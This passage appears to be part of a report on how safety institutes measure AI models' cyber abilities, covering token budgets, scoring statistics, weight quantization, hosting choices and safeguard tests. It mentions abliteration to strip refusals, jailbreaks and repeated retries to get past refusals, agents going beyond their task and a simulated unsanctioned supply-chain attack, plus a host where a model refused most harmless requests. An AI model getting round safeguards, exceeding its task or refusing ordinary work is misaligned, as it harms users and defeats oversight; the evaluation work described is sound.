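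AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. It used 78 of its own puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The number of tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. A one-hour task already takes millions of tokens, and a 20-hour task would need about 8 to 20 times as many. The results vary a lot around this trend, but it explains why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

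Extra tokens don't help every model on the range. In the data behind *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, three of five models were still making progress on The Last Ones as they approached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the skill to get further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the end of the chain, where it had few steps left. AISI still expected performance to improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

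This matters for security because the extra progress takes no expertise. Anyone who can pay for a longer run can raise the limit.

### Cost per success

A budget also determines what a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On one task involving misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost an average of $3.81, so the expected cost per success was $224, which many criminals could afford despite the low success rate.

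Failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones because they run until they reach the limit. In Irregular's second example, an attempt cost $40.18 on average, but a successful one cost $7.15. The model succeeded 4.16% of the time, so each success cost $965 including failed attempts.

The token limit changes the result. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, and tokens cost $1 per million. One attempt succeeds after 2 million tokens, nine after 5 million, fifteen after 10 million and five after 50 million. The other 70 never succeed. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

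| Token limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 million | 10 | $497 | $50 |
| 10 million | 25 | $947 | $38 |
| 50 million | 30 | $3,947 | $132 |

With a very low token limit, the tester pays for 100 attempts, almost all of which stop too early. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens lets many more finish, so the cost per success falls. Beyond that, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. Raising the limit to 50 million brings five more successes for an extra $3,000, or $600 each.

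AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. They suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget, which makes sense for estimating what an attacker would pay but is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability. In the example, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would miss five successes, and on a harder task, late successes might be the only ones.

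The measure also assumes that an attacker can keep trying. Irregular has in mind criminals who attack many systems and lose little when an attempt fails. Against a well-defended target, the first failure might alert the security team and lead it to block that route of attack, in which case the chance of success on an early attempt matters more than the average cost. Prices fall over time, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. If a model never succeeds, it has no cost per success, and the useful figure is how much the testers spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is much better evidence of a limit to the model's ability than one abandoned after $2.

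### CAISI's weighted tokens

CAISI uses the same ReAct agent but counts tokens differently. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2 counted output tokens at 100%, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it.

Take an attempt with 100,000 output tokens, 300,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens:

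100,000 + (0.23 × 300,000) + (0.02 × 10,000,000) = 369,000 weighted tokens

CAISI's limit for capture-the-flag tasks was 1 million weighted tokens, so this agent would have used 37% of its budget. AISI counts all input and output in full, which gives 10.1 million tokens. If the conversation grew steadily, the agent would have reached AISI's limit of 2.5 million after about half of its turns, because it rereads more text in later turns and so uses more tokens.

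With this mix of tokens, CAISI's "1M" equals about 27 million tokens by AISI's count, which is between AISI's low and high limits. The conversion depends on the mix, so an agent that reasoned at length and made few tool calls would use up CAISI's budget after far fewer tokens.

CAISI's weights closely match how companies charge for their models. A new input token counts as 25% of an output token when the model first reads it, because it falls under both input categories, and as 2% each time the model rereads it. An example price list in AISI's guide to limits has the same ratios for one OpenAI model: $0.50 per million output tokens, $0.125 to store new input and $0.01 to read it again. A weighted token is therefore probably best understood as a rough unit of cost.

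The cost of a weighted token varies between models. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Testing each model with the same budget in dollars would therefore give a different comparison from testing each with the same number of tokens, though the extra attempts would be of little use if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

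For ExploitBench, CAISI kept the benchmark's limit of 300 turns instead of setting a token budget, so a model that writes longer messages can use more tokens.

### Choosing between low and high budgets

AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but keeps it mainly so that it can compare new models with older ones. It has results from older models at that budget, and it can't retest a closed model with 50 million tokens after the developer has retired it.

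A low limit also keeps the best models from solving every task. AISI found that without one, success rates on its puzzles were too high for it to calculate time horizons. METR (2026) lists this as a general reason to fix a low budget, since a larger one can saturate a benchmark. METR contrasts this with raising the budget until scores level off, which comes closer to measuring a model's full ability but doesn't work if scores keep rising.

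The low limit can also distort comparisons between models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget can make them look closer to older ones than they are. It also affects estimates of progress. AISI's time-horizon trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small budget could also make open-weight models look closer to the leading closed ones, if the closed models are better at using a large budget. To check for this in its July 2026 comparison, AISI repeated the puzzles with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

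One solution is to use both a small and a large token budget. In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI used a budget of 2.5 million tokens to compare models as far back as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 50 million to test recent models on practitioner and expert puzzles. A better solution is to report the whole curve of success against budget, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

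Large budgets are expensive to repeat for every new model, so AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve additional tasks. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. These predictions would need to be checked regularly against full-length attempts, since newer models have tended to make better use of extra tokens than earlier ones.

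## From test runs to scores

At the end of a test, an institute has hundreds of records, each marking one attempt as a success or a failure. It then has to turn these records into a score, and the right score depends on what the institute wants to know.

### Mean success rate and pass@k

The simplest score is the mean success rate. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 puzzles, or 350 attempts in all. A model that succeeded in 210 of them would have a mean success rate of 60%. The rate estimates how often a single attempt at such a puzzle will succeed.

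Testers who want to know whether a model can solve a task when it has several tries use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%. At 30%, pass@10 is already 97%.

Two models with the same mean success rate can differ greatly on pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while a second solves every task half of the time. Both have a mean of 50%, but with ten attempts at each task, the first still solves only half of them (a pass@10 of 50%), while the second is expected to solve nearly all of them (a pass@10 of 99.9%). The second is much more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but an attacker who gets only one chance would do equally well on average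 with either.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 joint exercise, in which two models each made ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode puzzles. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the puzzles, and the other did so for 49%. The report suggests using pass@k in future exercises where one success is enough. Lee and Brumley's best-of-three scoring of ExploitBench follows the same idea.

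Pass@k is a crude measure when attempts are few. After ten attempts at a task, the estimate of pass@10 is either 0% or 100%, so a task solved once counts as much as a task solved ten times. Testers can get a steadier figure by choosing a k smaller than the number of attempts and calculating the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 231 of the 252 possible groups of five contain a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%.

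Even so, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) found, using simulated data and mathematics competitions, that model rankings based on pass@k took more attempts to settle than rankings based on average success. It proposes reporting an average with an interval around it, and adding attempts until the interval is narrow enough. That is probably the better way to rank models. But the two invented models above have the same average, so an average doesn't replace pass@k for judging what a persistent attacker could do.

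### How little ten attempts settle

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. Its true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of attempts, could be far from 30%. An exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare at the upper end.

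| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 9% |

According to AISI, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. This difference is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time by chance. The later version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

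More attempts would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from 21% to 40%. At AISI's price of about $85 for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, compared with about $850 for 10.

Perfect scores and zeros are uncertain too. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. On ExploitBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to gain any control inside V8's protective barrier on all 41 flaws. This suggests that it would succeed on fewer than 9% of recent V8 flaws, if the 41 are typical of them.

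Tests with many tasks have a further problem, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out the same way. If a model succeeded in half of AISI's 350 attempts and the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But if the model always passed or always failed each puzzle, the repeat attempts would add no information. AISI would then have only 70 independent results, and the margin for estimating the model's success rate on other puzzles of the same kind would be about 12 points.

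Extra attempts at the same tasks therefore soon stop helping much. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. After that point, a tester would usually learn more by spending the money on new tasks.

These margins affect some comparisons between leading models. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI scores GPT-5.5 at 70.5% and Mythos Preview at 65.6%. Each score has a standard error of just under 3 points, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction. If the two results came from separate sets of puzzles, the 4.9-point gap could easily be luck.

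The two averages came from the same 285 puzzles, so comparing the models puzzle by puzzle would remove the noise caused by differences in puzzle difficulty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the statistics package evalstats, recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Such a comparison needs each model's result on every puzzle, which the averages don't provide.

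Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is much more certain, at 16.5 points with a standard error of 1.1 on each score. That standard error is probably too small, because it is about what 2,000 independent results would give. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, and the results for each flaw aren't independent, since an agent that can't trigger the flaw also misses all its higher flags. The lead would probably still exceed a more realistic margin of error.

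### HiBayES

AISI built a statistical method called HiBayES (short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling) for data like these, which have few attempts, grouped by task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to averaging all the results and calling the model with the highest average the best. The method comes with free software.

The analyst first defines the levels of the data. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks to benchmarks, and benchmarks may belong to wider domains such as coding. The analyst keeps individual results instead of averaging them first, so the method can separate variation between attempts from variation between tasks.

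The analyst next decides how much the results on one task should affect the estimate for another. HiBayES uses partial pooling, which estimates each task's success rate from its own results and pulls that estimate towards the average for the task's group. This is a compromise between treating every task separately, which would turn two successes in two attempts into a success rate of 100%, and giving all tasks the same rate, which would ignore that some are harder.

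The pull toward the average works like adding a few imaginary attempts to the real ones. Suppose a model's average on a benchmark is 40%, and the pull is equivalent to five attempts, two of them successes. On a task with 2 successes in 2 real attempts, the estimate is (2 + 2) / (2 + 5), or 57%. On a task with 20 successes in 20 real attempts, it is (20 + 2) / (20 + 5), or 88%. The pull matters less as real attempts accumulate. Its strength also depends largely on the data, because the average is a poor guide to any one task when tasks in the group vary widely, and the pull is then weak.

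The method is Bayesian, so the analyst begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test. The software combines the prior with the results to produce an updated spread of plausible rates, called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range containing 95% of the posterior. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a credible interval of about 11% to 61%, slightly narrower than the exact interval above.

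When a decision depends on a threshold, the posterior is useful because it gives the probability that the true rate is above it. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that a model counts as concerning once it scores above 25% on a benchmark. The test isn't precise enough to distinguish 24.9% from 25.1%, so it makes little sense to call one harmless and the other risky. For 3 successes in 10 and the same even-handed prior, the probability that the true rate is above 25% is about 71%, and the people responsible can decide whether that is high enough to act on.

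Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior is subjective. AISI replies that the analyst has to state the prior openly, so others can challenge it, and that the data can easily overturn a mild prior. This reply is persuasive when there are many results. With ten attempts, a different prior can change the answer noticeably, and a careful analyst would show how much.

HiBayES also deals with uneven amounts of data. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is 78%, while HiBayES put the model's overall performance midway between the two domains. Neither figure is wrong, but the plain average is higher mainly because there were more reasoning questions.

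Analysts can also compare several statistical models to see which would best predict new results. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose agents, the AI models mostly either passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. A simple binomial model fits such data badly because it assumes that tasks with the same listed features have the same success rate. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted much better, and AISI recommends it for agent tests. The joint exercise also used a beta-binomial model, with tasks grouped within benchmarks, and found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did.

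AISI compares two models by checking whether their credible intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, AISI concludes that the models differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, AISI treats the models as equivalent. This last rule is risky with small samples, which produce wide intervals. For example, the interval for a model with 3 successes in 10 attempts would contain the interval for a model with 500 successes in 1,000, but 10 attempts are too few to conclude that the two are equally good.

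Statisticians also disagree about how small a sample can be. AISI's paper presents HiBayES as reliable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, whereas *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15, below which its software reports no statistics. Partial pooling can help with a puzzle that has five attempts, because it can use results from dozens of similar puzzles, but it can do much less for ten attempts at a cyber range when the institute has only one or two other ranges.

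### CAISI's ability scores

CAISI needed to combine many benchmarks into one score, but some models lacked results on some benchmarks. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Averaging each model's available results would favour models tested on easier benchmarks.

CAISI's solution comes from item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together. A question is hard if even strong students miss it, and a student is strong if they answer hard questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

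p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds about 73% of the time. A computer tries out values of θ and δ until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible.

CAISI then converts θ to points, on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 200-point difference means about three times the odds. Only differences between scores matter, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary.

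In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, which multiplies the odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, and gives a probability of about 76%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and gives a probability of 93%.

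The same gap in points means a different gap in percentages when the task is harder or easier:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The models are almost equally likely to succeed on easy tasks, but on hard ones GPT-5.5 is six times as likely to succeed as V4 Pro. A points scale can therefore be more informative than average scores on a benchmark that has become too easy.

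CAISI gives these three scores 95% confidence intervals of ±27 or ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is probably between 160 and 238 points, so the 76% could be between about 72% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749, with a wider interval of ±46 points, can't be clearly distinguished from V4 Pro's.

These scores cover five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives each domain equal weight so that 285 security puzzles don't count for more than 30 mathematics problems. Cybersecurity therefore accounts for only a fifth of the score, and GPT-5.5's 93% is not its chance of solving a hacking task.

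In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate statistical model to cyber benchmarks. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but in cybersecurity similar to Opus 4.6, which was released two months after GPT-5.2. CAISI uses both the overall and cybersecurity scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

CAISI's formula is a one-parameter model, meaning that it estimates only the difficulty of each task. It therefore assumes that a stronger AI model is more likely to succeed on every task, and that the odds rise by the same factor on all of them. The May results don't entirely fit this assumption, because V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but 14 points lower on the security puzzles. A single number for ability can't represent an AI model that is relatively good at mathematics and poor at security.

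The formula also does not account for lucky guesses, though one of the science benchmarks is multiple choice. More complicated versions can add a guessing rate for each question, or let some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. These versions need more data to fit, and with 35 models there are at most 35 sets of results for each task. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. That is reasonable for a broad ranking, but the formula is less suitable for predicting how one model will do on one kind of task.

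The method also lets CAISI fill in missing results. V4 Pro's score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is imputed, or estimated from a subset of the puzzles. Suppose a model attempts 100 of the 285 puzzles and solves 40. If other models' results show that those 100 were easier than the rest, 40% is too high an estimate for the whole set. With item response theory, CAISI predicts the missing results from the model's estimated ability and each puzzle's difficulty, then averages them with the actual results.

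Imputing a score is better than ignoring the difference in difficulty, but the result depends on the same assumptions as the formula. If V4 Pro were unusually bad at the kind of puzzle it hadn't attempted, the estimate would be too high. CAISI marks the 32% with asterisks and, unlike the measured cyber scores in its later assessment, gives it no margin of error. This uncertainty matters because the 32% is V4 Pro's only score there on a current cyber benchmark.

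### Time horizons

A score of 800 points is meaningful only to someone who knows how other models scored. AISI's time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a human expert would need. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's puzzles and the model has 2.5 million tokens.

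To calculate a horizon, AISI compares a model's success rates with the time each task takes a human, then estimates the task length at which success falls to 80%. A lower threshold can give a much longer horizon. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes.

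The human times are uncertain because many are experts' estimates and AISI has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If all the times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the measured rate of progress would not change. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would make progress look faster or slower than it is.

AISI measures that rate as a doubling time, by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

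The curve is based on only a few models, so AISI recalculated the doubling time with each one left out in turn. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The agreement suggests that the trend isn't peculiar to AISI's puzzles, though the two organisations tested many of the same models. Neither check addresses the token limit, which also affects the trend.

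Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out far above both trend lines, but AISI could not say by how much. It estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which the model starts to fail, and these two hardly failed even on the longest tasks. Without the token limit, GPT-5.5 solved even the one long task that it had not reliably solved before. The longest task is 12 hours long, and a model that never fails at that length would get the same results whether its horizon was 15 hours or several days.

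Six tasks are also too few to be sure of the lower end. Even if a model solves all six, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on other tasks of that length starts at 54%, well below the 80% threshold. AISI shows this kind of uncertainty by resampling. It draws tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws attempts within each task and recalculates the horizon, repeating the whole process 1,000 times. For the two newest models, the results are very widely spread at the upper end.

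When AISI published these estimates in May, it did not know whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It does not appear to have published a newer doubling time since. The Zero Energy result of December 2026 shows that progress has continued, but AISI hasn't calculated horizons from its ranges because it has too few of them. A new estimate would need many more long tasks that the best models still sometimes fail, and experts willing to spend days being timed on them.

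## Setting up open- and closed-weight models for the same tests

Even when AISI and CAISI give two models the same puzzle, tools and token budget, the tests can differ in which version of each model is run, how precisely its weights are stored, how long it can reason and which filters are left on. The tester chooses these settings for an open-weight model, but the developer chooses several of them for a closed-weight model, and the tester may be unable to check what the developer chose.

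Filters are the simplest example. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of puzzles, but a filter cuts off a third of one model's attempts at random. That model scores 40%, and anyone who saw only the scores would conclude it was worse at hacking.

### Running a downloaded model

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and installed them on cloud servers that it managed itself. It sent no prompts to Z.ai's service or to other companies that host the model.

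CAISI had to choose between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2's weights. The model has about 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). At 16-bit precision, each weight takes up two bytes, so the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 750 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used, has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so it can hold the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

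The saving comes from rounding. One common 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, so it stores 1.30 as 1.25. The standard 16-bit format has 1,024 values there and stores 1.30 as about 1.2998. The errors are small and partly cancel out, but they can occasionally change which token the model outputs. In a long attempt, one different command can change what the agent does next.

CAISI chose the 8-bit (FP8) version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, which makes the results relevant to ordinary use. But someone with enough hardware could run the 16-bit version, so CAISI also had to check that quantization hadn't made the model much worse.

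CAISI then used the settings that Z.ai recommends for context window size, maximum reply length, amount of reasoning and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the task). Another setting controls whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning on later turns. This can matter a lot in agent tests, because a model that loses its reasoning after every command has to work out its plan again.

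Two more settings, temperature and top_p, control randomness. Suppose the model gives one next token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, it picks them at those rates. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and it picks the first token 94% of the time. Top_p excludes unlikely tokens. With a top_p of 0.95, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a tester set the temperature far too high, the agent would make strange choices and mistype commands, which the tester might mistake for a lack of skill.

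### Reproducing the developer's scores

To rule out faults like these, CAISI ran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on both. A damaged copy of the weights or a badly wrong setting would probably have lowered the scores.

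The check can detect large faults but might miss small ones. CAISI's score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 2 points, so a 3-point loss from quantization could go unnoticed. Both tests also consist of separate questions that a model can answer without tools, so they wouldn't reveal a fault in how the server handles tool calls, or one that appears only after the model has read 100,000 tokens.

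An agent benchmark would test more of the set-up, but its results are harder to reproduce because the scaffold and budget affect them too. For example, CAISI's scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

An institute can also reproduce a developer's score and still disagree about how good the model is. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the same procedure and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's report had shown the model roughly level with leading US models, but CAISI found that it lagged behind them on tests not in that report, including the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it hadn't picked them to make the model look weak. Because CAISI had reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score,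 a faulty installation is a less likely explanation for the low scores.

### Why the host matters

A tester could avoid most of this work by renting the model from a company that already runs it. But that company may have quantized the weights further, shortened the context window, changed the settings or added a filter, and it may not tell its customers. CAISI warns that tests run through hosted services may give different results, especially tests of security and safeguards.

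*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared how Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, behaved on Moonshot's own service and on Together, a host that ran the official weights without a filter. The model appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests on Moonshot's service, but refused 4% on Together.

Agarwal attributes the higher figure to Moonshot's filter, because Moonshot returned empty replies to most of the harmless requests. The model also had reasoning switched on at Moonshot and off at Together, which may explain part of the difference. But an institute that relied on Moonshot's service would have described Kimi K3 as far more cautious than the downloadable weights are.

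AISI also avoided the developers' own services when it tested open-weight models for its July comparison. Its account doesn't name the hosts it used or the precision of the weights, so outsiders would find it harder to repeat the tests exactly.

When a developer launches a model before releasing its weights, testers may briefly have no choice of host. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the weights were due. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Until the weights came out, testers had to treat Kimi K3 much like a closed-weight model.

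Z.ai later delayed releasing the weights for its next model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay like this gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. Until the release, though, testers have to accept whatever access the developer offers.

### Testing through a developer's service

CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it couldn't install the weights or choose their precision. It could only choose among the settings on offer, such as the level of reasoning. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and Claude Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro at "max". These are the developers' labels, and they may stand for very different amounts of reasoning.

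The tester also depends on the developer for the version of the model it tests. AISI reported on a later, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview only a month after the model's launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Any score for "Mythos Preview" therefore needs a date or checkpoint.

The version can also change after a test. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Early access gives the most warning, but if the developer then changes the model or its safeguards before launch, the results describe a version that nobody outside the company will use.

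For capability tests, the developer can also switch off its system-level safeguards, the filters and monitors it runs around the model. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these safeguards off. AISI did the same with GPT-6 Astra to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Switching filters off also removes one protection against agents that go beyond their task, as some did in an incident described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

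Testers without such an arrangement can't always complete their tests. SaferAI, a non-profit, couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An unfinished benchmark provides little evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do. The institutes' special access lets them measure closed-weight models more fully, but most other researchers can't repeat those measurements.

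### What stayed switched on

Switching off system-level safeguards leaves the model-level ones, which are the refusals the developer trained into the model. CAISI left these active in every model it tested, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, for example by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals.

| Situation | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
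|---|---|---|
| CAISI's capability tests | filters off, trained refusals on | no filters, trained refusals on |
| CAISI's safeguard tests | filters on, trained refusals on | no filters, trained refusals on |
| What a determined user can get | filters on, trained refusals on | no filters, trained refusals off |

CAISI treated both kinds of model alike in the capability tests. But the public faces filters on GPT-5.5 that CAISI didn't, and can remove GLM-5.2's refusals, which CAISI left in place.

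CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound. The tests measure how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts alone. Someone who can also edit the weights has more options, so misuse is at least as easy as the results suggest, and could be easier by an amount the tests don't measure. A capability score is likewise a lower bound if refusals reduced it.

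Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how capable the model could become at cyber tasks by training it further to be as good as possible at capture-the-flag tasks. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the modified versions still performed worse overall than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of cyber ability. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

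That approach comes closer to measuring what a well-funded attacker could do with downloaded weights, but it's much more work than running a test, because the institute would have to train each new model as well as host it. The result is also only an estimate of the worst case, since someone else might find a better way to train the model.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

Safeguard tests need a different set-up because they measure the protection that users encounter. CAISI ran the closed-weight models with the filters that each US developer applies for the public, since without them it would have tested versions that the public can't use. It added no filters to the open-weight models, because someone who hosts a copy wouldn't normally have any.

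GLM-5.2 had mixed results. CAISI first sent the model 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks. Each request made its malicious or unauthorised purpose explicit, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

CAISI then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed.

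CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many of the 300 available turns passed before the model refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, and CAISI concluded that its safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with an attack when the request isn't openly malicious.

The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference, but one test also consisted of single questions and the other of long tasks in which the agent used tools. To separate the effects of wording and format, CAISI would need to, for example, state a malicious purpose in the ExploitBench instructions. The sample is also small. With no refusals in ten tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from 0% to 31%.

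The ExploitBench result still matters more for security, because an attacker doesn't have to state a criminal purpose. A company checking its own software might give an agent almost the same instructions as an attacker would. If developers trained models to refuse every such task, defenders would also lose a useful tool.

AISI similarly reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. It got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the refused tasks a few times. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi refused none of the cyber tasks. AISI didn't need to modify Kimi or use a jailbreak, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

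So removing the refusals would probably have raised these models' cyber scores only slightly. The scores could still be too low if the testers failed to bring out the models' full abilities in other ways.

### The under-elicitation objection

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools, settings and budget that let a model perform at its best. Critics of AISI's results argue that its tests under-elicit open-weight models, which would make these models look further behind closed-weight ones than they are.

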